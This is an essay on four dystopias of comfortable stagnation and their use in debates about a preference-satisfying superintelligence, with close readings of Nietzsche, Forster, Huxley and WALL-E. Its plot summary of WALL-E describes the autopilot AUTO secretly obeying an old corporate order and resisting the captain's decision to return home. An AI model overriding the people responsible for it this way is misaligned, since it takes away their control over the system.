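# Comfortable-stagnation dystopias: Nietzsche's Last Man, The Machine Stops, Brave New World and WALL-E

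## The four works and what they have in common

A dystopia is an imagined society that its author wants readers to dread. In many of the best-known ones, rulers control people through fear, with police and torture rooms, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). In a smaller group, people have food, shelter and amusement, most of them are cheerful, and hardly anyone needs to threaten them. But they no longer grow in what they can do, understand or care about. This lasting condition can be called "comfortable stagnation".

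The four usual examples of comfortable-stagnation dystopias are the Last Man speech in Friedrich Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883), E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909), Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) and the Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008). People now often cite them as warnings about artificial intelligence, although only *WALL-E* contains anything its makers would have called that.

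### The stories

Nietzsche's work is the shortest, about a page of a speech. Zarathustra, a hermit who has spent ten years on a mountain, walks into a market place where a crowd is waiting for a tightrope walker. He tells them that humanity should aim at something higher than itself, which he calls the overman, and they laugh. He then tries to shame them by describing the most contemptible creature he can think of, the last human being ("the Last Man" in older translations). The last human beings have left the regions where life was hard. They still work, because work is entertaining, but they make sure it never strains them. They quarrel but make up quickly for the sake of their digestion. They take a little poison now and then for pleasant dreams, and a lot of it at the end for a pleasant death. Nobody is rich or poor, and nobody can be bothered to rule. "We invented happiness," they say,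 and blink. They provide their own comfort, and none of them objects to this life, since anyone who feels differently goes to the asylum voluntarily. The objection comes from Zarathustra, who is not one of them. The speech ends when the crowd interrupts him, shouting that he should turn them into these last human beings and keep the overman.

Forster's "The Machine Stops" is set in a far future in which people live underground, each alone in a small hexagonal room. The Machine supplies food, clothing, music, baths and literature at the press of a button, and a glowing plate lets each person see and hear several thousand acquaintances. People built the Machine, but they now worship its instruction book, which is published by the Central Committee that speaks for it. Vashti, who lectures on the history of music, is content with this life, but her son Kuno is not. He strengthens his muscles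 by pacing the railway platforms, then climbs a forgotten ventilation shaft and reaches the surface without a permit. The Machine's repair apparatus, a swarm of long white worms, catches him and drags him back. The Committee threatens him with "Homelessness", which means expulsion to the surface, where people believe the air is deadly. Some years later the Machine begins to fail. Sighing sounds interrupt the music, the bath water stinks, and one night the beds do not appear. No one can mend the Machine because no living person understands the whole system. When it stops, everyone underground dies, including Vashti and Kuno. Before they die, Kuno tells her that he has met people living on the surface.

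*Brave New World* takes place in the year 632 After Ford, under a World State governed by ten Controllers. Technicians grow its citizens in bottles, in five castes, and condition each caste to like the life that awaits it. A drug called soma relieves any remaining discontent. *Brave New World at 75* (Nicol, 2007) observes that threats are rarely necessary. Three men still object. Bernard Marx is too short for his caste, and Helmholtz Watson, who writes slogans, feels that he has something more important to write but doesn't know what it is. John, known as the Savage, is the son of a World State woman and grew up on a reservation in New Mexico, where he was educated by reading Shakespeare. After John tries to start a riot against soma, all three come before the Controller Mustapha Mond, who treats the matter with good humour. He sends Bernard and Helmholtz to islands where other misfits live,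 but keeps John back because he wants to continue the experiment. John tries to live alone, becomes a media spectacle and hangs himself, and the World State carries on undisturbed. *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness* (Farrell, 2023) reads Bernard and Helmholtz's story as an ironic comedy and John's as a parody of tragedy.

Andrew Stanton's *WALL-E* opens on Earth in 2805, seven hundred years after a corporation called Buy n Large moved humanity off a planet buried in rubbish and onto giant starships. On one of them, the Axiom, the passengers have become so fat and weak that they live in hovering chairs while robots bring them whatever they ask for, and nobody complains. Explaining the look of the ship to Pixar, the production designer, Ralph Eggleston, said that "the passengers don't have to think". When a probe returns from Earth with a living seedling, proof that people could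 go home, the captain wants to go back. The autopilot, AUTO, has a secret order from the corporation's chief executive, recorded in 2110, never to let the ship return. In their quarrel, as quoted on IMDb's *WALL·E* page, AUTO promises the captain that he will survive aboard the Axiom, and he answers, "I don't want to survive. I want to live." He gets out of his chair, switches AUTO off and takes the ship back, and the passengers begin restoring the planet alongside the robots. Stanton felt that half of a test audience expected the passengers to die out soon afterwards, so the closing credits now continue the story in pictures to show that they survive.

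### Wells and his heavens

Forster and Huxley both wrote against H. G. Wells, the English novelist who did more than anyone of his time to make a scientifically planned future look attractive. In his *Men Like Gods* (1923), for example, a party of contemporary Englishmen accidentally lands in a parallel world whose people long ago eliminated aggression through breeding and education. They have no parliament, private wealth, police or prisons, and their motto, which Nicol quotes, is "Our education is our government."

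Huxley found this preposterous. He said in The Paris Review's *The Art of Fiction No. 24* that *Brave New World* "started out as a parody" of *Men Like Gods* and then "got out of hand". He may have been simplifying the novel's origins. The two 1931 letters in which he discusses the work in progress attack the Wellsian utopia in general without naming *Men Like Gods*, and scholars have proposed at least five other works by Wells as further sources. Wells took the novel personally, complaining that a writer of Huxley's standing had "no right to betray the future as he did in that book."

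*Brave New World* attacks a particular use of planning, but Huxley was not an opponent of planners as such. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Huxley, Aldous*, readers have taken the novel for a decisive refutation of Wells's later utopias. That overstates the case, because the World State is, as Farrell points out, "not precisely Wellsian". Wells wanted a disinterested elite, whom he called samurai, to improve the species and free it from drudgery, and Huxley often endorsed the idea. In essays of the same period as the novel, Huxley also argued for eugenics and allowed that dictatorship and scientific propaganda might be the only means of saving civilisation from anarchy. His Controllers, however, run things for the sake of stable production and consumption. On Farrell's account, Huxley was revolted by a ruling class that panders to the masses, giving them shallow pleasures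 to keep them quiet.

Forster's target is harder to identify. In the preface to a collection of his stories he called this one a reaction to one of Wells's "earlier heavens", a remark that 向井 (2010) cites in *E.M.フォースターのS.F.「機械は止まる」*, a Japanese study of the story. Kohn (1996), in the short annotation *The Machine Stops*, quotes a stronger wording, "a counterblast to one of the heavens". Flaherty (2020), in *‘The Machine Stops’*, argues that Forster meant *A Modern Utopia* (1905) and finds him responding to it at almost every level. Glenn (2015), in *Radium Age 100 (39)*, names *When the Sleeper Wakes* (1899), with its tiered underground London and vast rail network. The similar scenery supports Glenn, but it shows only where Forster got his setting. Flaherty's claim is about the ideas, so both may be right. 向井 adds that Wells was no simple optimist, since in *The Time Machine* (1895) he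 had imagined humans degenerating into a pretty race above ground and an ugly one below it.

The other two works did not come out of this quarrel. Nietzsche wrote about the Last Man twelve years before *The Time Machine* appeared. Stanton began *WALL-E* in 1994 by asking about a robot that somebody forgot to switch off when humanity left Earth. He added the helpless passengers later, after a physiologist told him what long weightlessness does to the body.

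### The shared pattern

The four works are similar enough to compare on three points. One is whether comfort satisfies wants that people already have or wants that someone has deliberately produced and chosen to be easy to satisfy. Wants of the second kind are manufactured preferences.

| Work | Who arranges the comfort | Wants found or made | Does anyone inside object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* | The last human beings themselves; they have no ruler | Found, and then kept small by general agreement | No; those who feel differently commit themselves to the asylum |
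| *The Machine Stops* | The Machine, with a Central Committee | Found at first; later the Committee selects people to suit the Machine | Kuno, and before him the rebels of a "Great Rebellion" |
| *Brave New World* | Ten World Controllers | Made, starting before birth | Bernard and Helmholtz; John, who comes from outside |
| *WALL-E* | A corporation, then its robots under AUTO | Mostly found, in a culture of heavy consumption | No one, until the seedling arrives; then the captain |

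Forster's story fits the comparison least neatly. The Machine began by meeting wants people already had, and Forster blames the outcome on humanity's "desire for comfort". By Vashti's day, though, the Committee puts to death every infant who promises to be strong, on the ground that an athlete would be unhappy underground, and it refuses Kuno's request to become a father. The Machine also does not please its users especially well. Vashti finds the new food horrible, and she cannot have the smaller bed she would like because beds are the same size all over the world. She is content in large part because she has stopped expecting anything else.

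Most of the characters who object are people their society failed to shape. In The Machine Stops, Kuno is muscular. In Brave New World, Bernard is eight centimetres shorter than his caste's standard, Helmholtz is slightly too intelligent, and John grew up outside the society. The exception is the captain of the Axiom in WALL-E, who is as soft and ignorant as his passengers but changes his mind because he learns something. Forster and Huxley give their contented majorities no such chance, and are more pessimistic about whether such people could free themselves.

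### The question they are now used to answer

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at practically every kind of thinking. None of the four works contains one. Nietzsche describes no machine, Forster's Machine breaks down permanently once its repair apparatus needs repair, Huxley's Controllers are human, and AUTO, the autopilot in WALL-E, is obeying an order nearly seven centuries out of date. The works are still relevant because of a proposal that a superintelligence should aim to satisfy human preferences, meaning people's wants for one outcome over another. Such an AI could supply everyone with what the Machine and the World State supply, without the Machine's deterioration. If a superintelligence gave people what they want, would human development stop, and would that be bad?

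"What they want" can mean their present preferences, which are what they want now, or their informed preferences, which are what they would want if they knew and understood the alternatives. In *The Machine Stops*, Vashti's present preference is to stay in her room and listen to lectures. For most of the story we can't tell what her informed preference would be, because when her son describes the hills of Wessex, she concludes that he is mad. Forster lets her see what she has missed only in the last minutes of her life, when she can no longer act on it.

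The question also combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The causal claim is that satisfying people's wants makes them stop developing. The value claim is that comfortable stagnation is bad even if no one living in it minds. Suppose a man cooks because he cannot afford to eat out, and he gets better at it every year. Then he comes into some money, starts eating at the good restaurant downstairs and never learns another dish. The causal claim is true of him, because getting what he wanted ended his progress. But most of his friends, who now see more of him, would say that nothing bad has happened. His equally well-off neighbour keeps cooking because she enjoys it, so the causal claim is false of her. She may still believe that stopping would have been a pity.

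Evidence about how people behave can count for or against the claim that comfort causes stagnation, but the stories themselves are poor evidence for it. In three of the four, someone besides the contented people holds development back: the Committee kills the strong in *The Machine Stops*, the World State keeps science and history from its citizens in *Brave New World*, and AUTO has the seedling thrown away in *WALL-E*. Only Nietzsche's last human beings stop developing solely because they are comfortable.

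Observing behaviour could not settle the value claim, and characters in two of the works accept the facts but dispute that claim. Zarathustra's crowd hears the whole description of the Last Man and asks to live that way. In *Brave New World* the Savage tells Mond that the World State gave up art and science for its happiness, which he calls "a fairly high price", and Mond adds that it gave up religion too. Mond agrees that the culture looks horrible next to Shakespeare, but he says "Happiness is never grand" and thinks it is worth the loss.

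The works are meant to make the reader side against Mond. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term intuition pump for a story built to produce a particular judgement, and he recommended varying the details to see which ones produce it. Such details are easy to find here. *The Machine Stops* calls Vashti "a swaddled lump of flesh" before she has spoken a word. Bertrand Russell noticed the effect on himself when he reviewed *Brave New World*. He tried hard to believe that Huxley's well-regulated world would be an improvement on his own, and at moments he could think it, but he never managed to feel it. One source of the revulsion, he suggested in the passage that Nicol quotes, is that "we do not value happiness as much as we sometimes think we do."

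## Nietzsche's Last Man: contentment without longing

Russell suspected that people value happiness less than they think. Half a century earlier, Nietzsche had gone further in the Prologue to *Zarathustra*, claiming that something other than happiness gives a life its worth, and that a person can lose it and still be thoroughly happy.

### What Zarathustra tells the crowd

The Last Man speech is Zarathustra's third attempt to move the same audience. He first announces the overman and tells the crowd that the greatest thing they can experience is "the hour of your great contempt", when they see that their happiness, reason, virtue, justice and pity amount only to "a pitiful contentment". When they laugh, he compares humanity to a rope over an abyss, with the animal at one end and the overman at the other, and lists the kinds of people he loves. Among them are the "great despisers", whom he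 loves because they are also great venerators, "arrows of longing for the other shore". The contempt he recommends therefore differs from low self-esteem, because it comes from comparing oneself with something one reveres.

Zarathustra's earlier attempts to persuade the crowd fail. He notices that his listeners are proud of their education, which sets them above goatherds, and decides to appeal to that pride. He describes the Last Man because he expects educated people to recoil from such a figure. The Last Man is the most contemptible of all because he "can no longer have contempt for himself".

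Unlike the idle humans of *WALL-E*, whom others feed and govern, Nietzsche's last human beings work and have no ruler. They are well informed, since each "is clever and knows everything that has happened", and they consider earlier ages insane. They treat illness as a sin, and the last human being "lives longest". Judged by health, life expectancy, equality and public order, their society would have ranked above any that existed in 1883.

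The last man's failing shows in the questions he asks. "What is love? What is creation? What is longing? What is a star?" he says, and blinks. He knows everything that has happened, but he seems to lack the experiences that would give these words meaning.

No ruler made the last human beings the way they are, so a reader who objects to their condition has to object to the life itself. A reader who dislikes the World State in Brave New World can instead blame the Controllers for what they did to people.

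### The argument from longing

Zarathustra preaches more than he argues, but we can draw an argument from his three speeches. A human life gets its worth from longing for something beyond what one already is, and only people who are dissatisfied with themselves long in this way. The Last Man is satisfied with himself, so he longs for nothing, and his life has lost its worth however pleasant it may be. To notice the loss, he would have to feel contempt for himself, which he can no longer do, so the fact that he doesn't mind is no evidence that his life still has worth.

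The claim that he cannot notice explains how a whole society could lose something important without one complaint. It also throws out the testimony of everybody who is content. A woman who has thought for years about her quiet life and judged it a good one will say that she is missing nothing, and so will someone who has lost the ability to tell. Nietzsche gives no way of separating them. (John Stuart Mill's proposal was to ask people who have known both conditions.)

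It is also doubtful that longing requires dissatisfaction with oneself. Zarathustra is a counterexample. He comes down from his mountain because he has too much wisdom, like a bee with too much honey. He is weary of it only because he has nobody to give it to, and he says he loves anyone "whose soul is overfull". A biologist, too, may badly want to know how a protein folds and think no less of herself for not knowing yet. Longing does need a gap between how things are and how they might be, but the gap need not be in the person who longs. This weaker requirement is enough for Nietzsche's purpose, since the last human beings believe they have already invented happiness and see no gap anywhere.

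The claim that longing gives life its worth is harder to assess. Paul Katsafanas, a philosopher at Boston University, defends something close to it in *Fugitive Pleasure and the Meaningful Life* (2015). He argues that when Nietzsche warned of nihilism, the conviction that life has no meaning, he feared that people would lack "higher values", even though anyone with emotions, habits and aims still values something. Higher values demand a great deal, arouse powerful emotions, can lead to tragic conflicts, exclude other commitments and tend to create a community among those who share them. The last human beings lack such values. They value their digestion, their sleep and their neighbours' warmth, but nothing that would require them to give up any of these. Huddleston (2017), in *Nietzsche on Nihilism*, likewise treats the last man as the epitome of the nihilist who is committed to no larger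 meaning. Katsafanas adds that people without higher values undermine their own deepest aim and miss a central form of happiness. If he is right, the last human beings are worse off by a standard that is partly their own.

Longing can also lead to fanaticism. In *The Fanatic and the Last Man*, Katsafanas sets out a dilemma that he finds in Nietzsche. If thinking critically about our commitments weakens them, a person can either keep thinking until hers wither and become the last man, or shield some of them from criticism and become a fanatic. The fanatic has plenty of longing, so if longing were enough to give a life its worth, his would be among the best. The worth of a life must therefore depend heavily on what a person longs for. Nietzsche offers little help in deciding what that should be. Zarathustra asks his listeners to will that the overman shall be the meaning of the earth, but he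 gives them no reason to.

The dilemma also affects the causal claim. If people become last human beings by reasoning themselves out of every commitment, comfort is not the whole cause and may not be the main one. The lines about knowing everything and endlessly mocking it support this reading. But Nietzsche describes the condition much more fully than he explains how people get into it.

### A monk, an Epicurean and a craftsman

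Zarathustra uses "contentment" loosely. It can mean being at peace with one's life, having got what one wanted, or no longer striving for anything beyond what one has. A person often has one of these without the others.

A contented monk is at peace because he has stopped wanting most things, but he still longs for God. Zarathustra meets such a man in the Prologue, an old hermit who spends his days in the forest making songs in praise of God, laughing, weeping and growling as he sings. Zarathustra thinks the hermit is behind the times, since he has not heard that God is dead, but has no harsh word for him, and they part laughing like two boys. Zarathustra would object to what the monk longs for, but could not accuse him of lacking longing.

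An Epicurean is a much harder case, because from the outside it might be hard to tell him apart from the last human being. Epicurus, a Greek philosopher of the fourth and third centuries BC, taught that the best life is free from pain and anxiety, and that the way to get it is to want little. His follower eats simple food with friends, stays out of politics, and is at peace with what he has. The last human being also minds his stomach and avoids the burdens of ruling. But the Epicurean can explain what ambition is and why he gave it up, whereas the last human being has to ask what longing means.

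If Nietzsche's objection applies to the Epicurean, it is an objection to a considered philosophy of life and needs a better argument than ridicule. If it does not, the trouble with the last human beings is that they no longer understand the alternatives, so their preferences are uninformed. That complaint is easier to defend but narrower, because it would not apply to a society of Epicureans who had knowingly stopped developing.

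A sixty-year-old chair-maker who makes very good chairs may have no wish to make better ones, and may long for nothing else. But every piece of wood behaves differently, and he would be ashamed to sell a bad chair, so he can still feel contempt for his own work. The Prologue's nearest equivalent is the tightrope walker, who falls while the crowd watches. Dying, he calls himself little more than an animal that people taught to dance with blows and treats. He does not sound like a man longing for the other shore. Zarathustra disagrees with him, saying that he made danger his vocation and that there is nothing contemptible in that, and later carries the body away to bury it himself. Apparently Zarathustra can respect a person for doing something difficult, even without longing.

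### Wanting resistance

Bernard Reginster, a philosopher at Brown University, puts difficulty at the centre of his interpretation of Nietzsche. In *Nietzsche's New Happiness*, Reginster (2007) begins with boredom, recounting how the novelist Stendhal longed for three years to study mathematics in Paris and was bored when he got there. Arthur Schopenhauer, the German philosopher whom Nietzsche first followed and then opposed, argued that we lose interest in things once we stop wanting them, as with water when we are no longer thirsty. But we also want to have something to want, and that desire goes unmet as soon as the others are satisfied. Schopenhauer concluded that life swings between pain and boredom.

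Reginster thinks this is nearly right. A prisoner wants to get out but is still bored, because there is nothing he can do about it. People with plenty to do are also bored if it is too easy. So a bored person lacks a challenging activity. Reginster argues that Nietzsche's "will to power" is the desire for such activity, or more exactly the desire to overcome resistance. Nietzsche writes that the will to power is never satisfied without opponents and resistance. This counts against the common reading of the phrase as a desire to dominate, since someone who only wanted to dominate would be delighted with an opponent who gave in at once.

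Satisfying the desire to overcome resistance ends the activity that the desire seeks. A chess player, for example, has to want to win, or she isn't really playing, but she also has to want an opponent who might stop her. Constant defeat would frustrate her, yet when she wins, the activity she wanted is over. Replaying the same beaten opponent won't bring it back, so she needs a new and perhaps harder challenge. For Schopenhauer, this restlessness showed that happiness is impossible. On Reginster's reading, Nietzsche takes it to be a feature of the good life. *Happiness as a Faustian bargain* (Reginster, 2004) finds a similar wish in Goethe's Faust, who asks the devil for food that does not satisfy and a game that nobody can win, and wants to die if he ever lies down "upon a bed of ease".

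This account improves on the argument from longing because it explains what the last human beings have lost without appealing to the overman or to self-contempt. They have arranged things so that they meet no resistance in their work or from one another. The chair-maker also gets some credit on this account, though perhaps not full credit, because Reginster's Nietzsche wants fresh problems and the chair-maker has solved most of his.

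But the account makes the last human beings less plausible. If people want resistance as such, those who meet none should get bored, and boredom should lead them to start things. Nietzsche's last human beings are never bored, and nobody outlasts them. Either they have lost the will to power, or it was never as general as Nietzsche claimed. Only evidence about real people can decide whether satisfied people stop striving. Reginster also relies on several notes that Nietzsche never published. He grants that the idea that difficulty adds to an achievement's value would need careful analysis, but he does not attempt it there.

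### Everyone, or a few great individuals?

Nietzsche may not have been worried about ordinary people at all. In her introduction to Thomas Common's translation, *Thus Spake Zarathustra*, his sister, Elisabeth Förster-Nietzsche, quotes his early essay "Schopenhauer as Educator", where he writes, "Mankind ought constantly to be striving to produce great men", and calls this its only duty. She was a partisan guide to her brother's ideas, but much of the Prologue supports this reading. Zarathustra calls human beings "a bridge and not a purpose". He warns that the soil will become too poor for any tall tree, but doesn't mention any harm to the grass.

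If that is the complaint, it gives little support to the value claim as most people would understand it. It would mean that the last human beings are useless for producing the overman, a goal they never agreed to and most readers don't share. Their own lives might still be perfectly good. Someone who thinks each person's life matters for its own sake could hear the whole speech and find nothing to regret in it.

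The text also gives some support to a more generous reading. Zarathustra tells everybody in the market place that they still have enough chaos in them to give birth to a "dancing star". And the desire Reginster describes is hardly aristocratic, since an amateur learning a difficult piano piece can have it as much as a conqueror. The argument therefore doesn't need Nietzsche's ranking of people, as long as whoever uses it says that the loss falls on each person who stops striving for anything. Many who cite the Last Man today seem to mean this, but it is a kinder view than Nietzsche's, so they can't claim his authority for it.

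### "Make us into these last human beings"

The crowd's request for the Last Man may not be a considered choice of comfortable stagnation. It may be a heckle. Somebody had already shouted that they had heard enough about the tightrope walker and wanted to see him, and Zarathustra feels that the crowd hates him even as it laughs: "There is ice in their laughter." Even if the request is sincere, the choice was lopsided. The Last Man comes with warmth, health, peace and a long life, while they have heard the overman described only as a sea, a bolt of lightning and a kind of madness. Nicholas Low, in an essay for The Point (2026), thinks that Nietzsche kept the overman vague on purpose, to bring out how limited our human perspective is. That may be good philosophy, but it leaves the listeners with little to choose. Their shout shows what they prefer now, but it is almost no evidence of what they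 would prefer if they were better informed.

The crowd in the market place shouts for Zarathustra to turn them into last men. An AI that acted on their present preferences would not need to deceive anyone, use force or condition infants to comply. So if comfortable stagnation is bad, an AI's obedience is no protection against it, because people can ask for it.

A person who asks for something usually remains the same person afterwards and can complain if it disappoints her. But the people in the crowd ask Zarathustra to make them into last men, who cannot feel contempt for themselves. If an AI granted that request and then asked whether everyone was satisfied, everyone would say yes, whether or not the request had been wise. So an AI cannot use later satisfaction to check a request to change what people are able to want. It would need a test it could apply beforehand.

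Nietzsche wrote the crowd's lines, so they are not evidence of what a real crowd would ask for. He also has everyone speak with one voice, whereas real populations include people who, like the tightrope walker, choose danger. An AI that served each person separately could give comfort to those who wanted it and dangerous challenges to those who preferred them. The last human beings have no use for such challenges because each of them "wants the same". Nor does the scene show that somebody should have overruled the crowd, and Zarathustra doesn't try to. *Nietzsche is not dead* argues that Nietzsche could not consistently have supported overruling them, since he could not foist his favourite virtues on anyone and had to leave people to decide whether to be strivers or slackers.

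### Fukuyama and Andreessen

Later writers have turned the Last Man into a warning about the success of modern societies. Francis Fukuyama put him in the title of *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), a book best known for its optimism about democracy and markets. *Nietzsche is not dead* identifies a gloomier theme in it, that even successful democracies risk decay without heroic projects and large ambitions. Zarathustra's complaint is different, since he despises the last human beings even though their kind is "ineradicable". If contented democracies decay, even someone who cares only about comfort has reason to worry, because the comfort won't last. Historical evidence could refute the claim that they decay, and a person could accept that claim and still reject Zarathustra's contempt for the last human beings.

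The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen uses the Last Man against critics of technology. In a section headed "The Enemy", *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) lists stagnation, the precautionary principle, the "ivory tower" and "Friedrich Nietzsche's Last Man", and quotes the Prologue at length. Andreessen omits the lines about warmth, health, the little pleasures of day and night, and who would want to rule or obey, and he stops before the crowd replies. The shortened quotation describes a clever, mocking conformist who could be mistaken for one of the experts on his list. His own programme might deliver the omitted comforts, because he wants technology to make everything people want abundant and to bring as many prices as possible down to zero.

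Andreessen answers the fear that abundance ends striving by following the economist Milton Friedman, holding that human wants are infinite and so there will always be more demand and more work. This addresses a worry about jobs but not Nietzsche's worry, because a last human being can want a new little pleasure every day forever without longing for anything. Andreessen seems to recognize the problem when he says a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals". Evidently he does not think that supplying people's wants is always good for them.

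Low argues that Andreessen's "technological supermen" would themselves be last men, because they dream of abolishing suffering, while the overman would not count suffering as an objection to life. City Journal's *Was Nietzsche a Techno-Optimist* makes a related criticism, that Nietzsche would almost certainly have dismissed this optimism as secularised Christianity, with technologists building the Kingdom of Heaven on Earth. Both have a point about Nietzsche, but Low is unfair to Andreessen, who praises risk and struggle and says that building something new is more fulfilling than wealth or fame. By Reginster's standard, an engineer absorbed in a hard problem is very far from being a last man.

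The manifesto is weaker on people who don't make technology. Its heroes are those who do, and the rest of humanity mostly receives what they make. A few thousand engineers could be happily overcoming resistance while leaving billions of other people with none to overcome. Even the engineers may lose their role, since Andreessen expects AI to become a "universal problem solver" and does not explain which problems it would leave for them.

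## Brave New World: people made to want what they get

Nietzsche's last human beings keep themselves contented without a ruler, whereas in Huxley's World State, ten Controllers and a large technical staff keep the citizens contented. Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, tells the Savage that the citizens "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get." A rich government can work toward the first half by supplying more, but to achieve the second it has to change what people want. If a man has ten wants and can satisfy only six, supplying the other four things or removing the other four wants would leave him with no unmet wants.

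### From the bottle to the island

The World State starts fitting people to their place in society at the Central London Hatchery, where technicians fertilise eggs in glass and sort the embryos into five castes. Each Alpha or Beta grows from its own egg. For Gammas, Deltas and Epsilons, the staff interrupt an egg's growth with X-rays, cold and alcohol, and it responds by budding into as many as ninety-six identical embryos. The people grown from one egg can staff a small factory, and the hatchery's Director calls the method one of the "major instruments of social stability".

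The embryos spend 267 days on a slow conveyor while technicians adjust each one to its future job. The lower the caste, the less oxygen it gets, which damages the brain first and then the skeleton. Future miners and steelworkers for the tropics pass through alternating warm and cool tunnels. Hard X-rays make them uncomfortable in the cool ones, so they leave the bottle with a horror of cold. Future rocket engineers, who will make repairs in flight, get a full supply of blood only when they are upside down, so they grow up truly happy only when standing on their heads. The Director tells his students that the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do".

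Nurses continue the work after birth. In the novel's second chapter, they set out roses and picture books for a group of eight-month-old Deltas, who crawl towards them squealing with pleasure. Once the babies are busy with the petals and pages, the head nurse sets off an explosion, a siren and alarm bells, and then an electric shock through the floor. When the nurses bring the roses and books back, the babies shrink away howling. After two hundred such lessons, the aversion will last for life. Nicol points out that John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourist psychology, had already used loud noises to make his subjects fear arbitrary things.

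The State conditions Deltas to hate books so that they will not waste time on them or read something that undoes their conditioning. It also conditions them to hate flowers. About a century earlier, it had taught the lower castes to love flowers so that they would keep travelling to the country and use up transport. They did travel, but they consumed nothing else, so the planners replaced the love of nature with a love of country sports that need elaborate equipment.

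Older children also learn in their sleep. Early experimenters tried to teach facts this way and produced a boy who could recite that the Nile is the longest river in Africa but burst into tears when asked which river was the longest. The State therefore uses sleep-teaching only for attitudes. A voice under the pillow tells Beta children that Alphas work too hard, that Deltas wear khaki, and that they are so glad to be Betas. They hear this 120 times a session, three sessions a week, for thirty months, about 47,000 times in all. This gives the Betas something close to what Huxley, in an essay of the same period that Farrell discusses, called the "infinitely precious experience" of belonging to a superior minority. He suggested that an egalitarian state would need secret societies, or even witches' covens, to provide that experience.

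Adults have the feelies, films that the audience can feel as well as see, and soma, a drug with a dose for every purpose from a half-holiday upwards. Mond also recommends soma for anger and impatience and calls it "Christianity without tears". Because health requires some excitement, everyone must take a monthly "Violent Passion Surrogate", which floods the body with adrenalin and causes the physical effects of fear and rage. The State has taught its citizens to hate solitude and arranges their days so that they are hardly ever alone.

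A few people still do not fit, and Mond sends them to islands. He tells Helmholtz that exile is a reward, because the islands hold the most interesting men and women in the world. He is glad there are so many islands, since he supposes that otherwise he would have to put such people "in the lethal chamber". Mond himself did unauthorised research as a young physicist, and his superiors let him choose between continuing it on an island and taking a career that might lead to a Controllership.

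### Manufactured preferences

The Deltas' wish to avoid roses is a manufactured preference, one the State deliberately created to be easy for the supplier to satisfy. The planners got rid of the love of primroses because it costs nothing to satisfy and their factories need customers. They replaced it with a want that is more expensive but that they can always meet at a profit.

Ordinary parents also shape their children's wants on purpose. Parents who read to their daughter every night hope she will come to love books. But they seldom choose that love because it will be convenient to supply, and they leave her able to decide at fourteen that books bore her. The Director boasts that the State's suggestions make up the mind that "judges and desires and decides", for life. A Beta who wanted to reconsider her opinion of Deltas would have to do it with a mind formed by hearing that opinion 47,000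 times.

Preferences can also shrink without anyone planning it. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, made "adaptive preferences" a standard topic with his book *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox does this to himself, probably without noticing, and it spares him frustration. Vashti's acceptance of her standard bed in *The Machine Stops* is much the same. Lowering the vine would often be enough to change the fox's mind, but handing a rose to a Delta in *Brave New World* only makes him scream, because he was conditioned in infancy to fear flowers.

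Suppose that parents give a girl music lessons from the age of four, and by twenty she can't imagine living without music. They produced the want deliberately, but it is too hard to satisfy to count as manufactured, since she will hear faults in her own playing for the rest of her life. Now suppose that the parents are poor and chose music because the church hall has a piano that anyone may use. By the definition, her love of music is at least partly manufactured, yet they do not seem to have wronged her. Manufacturing a preference is therefore not always bad. The Deltas' case is worse because the State also takes away their chance of acquiring other tastes.

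Usually nobody designs an addict's craving. A dealer who hands out free samples does, but the craving becomes harder to satisfy as the addict's tolerance grows. Many addicts also wish they did not have the craving, and their friends can side with them against it. This suggests that a want is bad if the person, on reflection, is not glad to have it. Many addicts' cravings fail this test, but the wants of the World State's citizens pass easily. The test therefore fails when whoever creates the wants also makes people glad to have them.

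An Epsilon is glad of his work. Mond says that it is no sacrifice for him, because it is "the line of least resistance". There is nothing wrong with the preferences of a man who happens to have a slow mind and enjoys sweeping floors, and the Epsilon's enjoyment may feel exactly the same. But the Epsilon would have been cleverer if a technician hadn't cut his oxygen when he was an embryo. It is hard to say what his informed preferences would be. To understand the alternatives he would need a much better mind, and Mond says that anyone with an Alpha's mind would go mad in an Epsilon's job. The better-informed Epsilon would hate the life that the actual one likes, but he would be such a different person that it isn't obvious why his opinion should count.

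### Mond's argument

In the sixteenth and seventeenth chapters Mond defends all this to the Savage. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People are happy when they get what they want and want nothing that they can't get.
2. They stay happy only in a stable society.
3. Serious art, free science, religion and heroism either cause instability or depend on it.
4. Happiness matters more than any of them.

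So a society that wants happiness has to give them up. The Savage mostly attacks the last premise, though the third deserves more attention than he gives it.

Mond concedes that *Othello* is better than the feelies, but he says that nobody can write a tragedy without social instability, and that people with no parents, wives or lovers to feel strongly about could not understand one. The Savage accepts this because he remembers how Helmholtz laughed at *Romeo and Juliet*. Helmholtz had admired the language, as Farrell notes, but the mention of fathers and mothers made him guffaw. His reaction is good evidence that people conditioned by the State can't follow Shakespeare, but Mond needs the stronger claim that happy people can't, and he doesn't support it.

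Mond has a better case on science. Any discovery might change something, so a government that wants nothing to change can't allow free research. He compares official science to a cookery book to which nobody may add a recipe without the head cook's permission. But by stability he means the absence of all change, and he justifies it by the Nine Years' War, asking what use truth or beauty is "when the anthrax bombs are popping all around you". Fear of anthrax bombs is a reason to control weapons research, but not an obvious reason to lock up *Othello*.

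Mond argues that his citizens don't need religion. He reads aloud from Cardinal Newman and the French philosopher Maine de Biran, who thought that people turn to God as they lose youth and prosperity. The World State's citizens keep both until they die, so they have no losses for religion to make up. The Savage objects that it is natural to believe in God when one is alone at night and thinking about death, and Mond replies that people are never alone now. Yet Mond thinks there "quite probably" is a God. By his own estimate, then, he is hiding from his citizens something that is probably true and that many people have thought more important than any other fact. He therefore cannot say that they would choose the same life if they knew what he knows.

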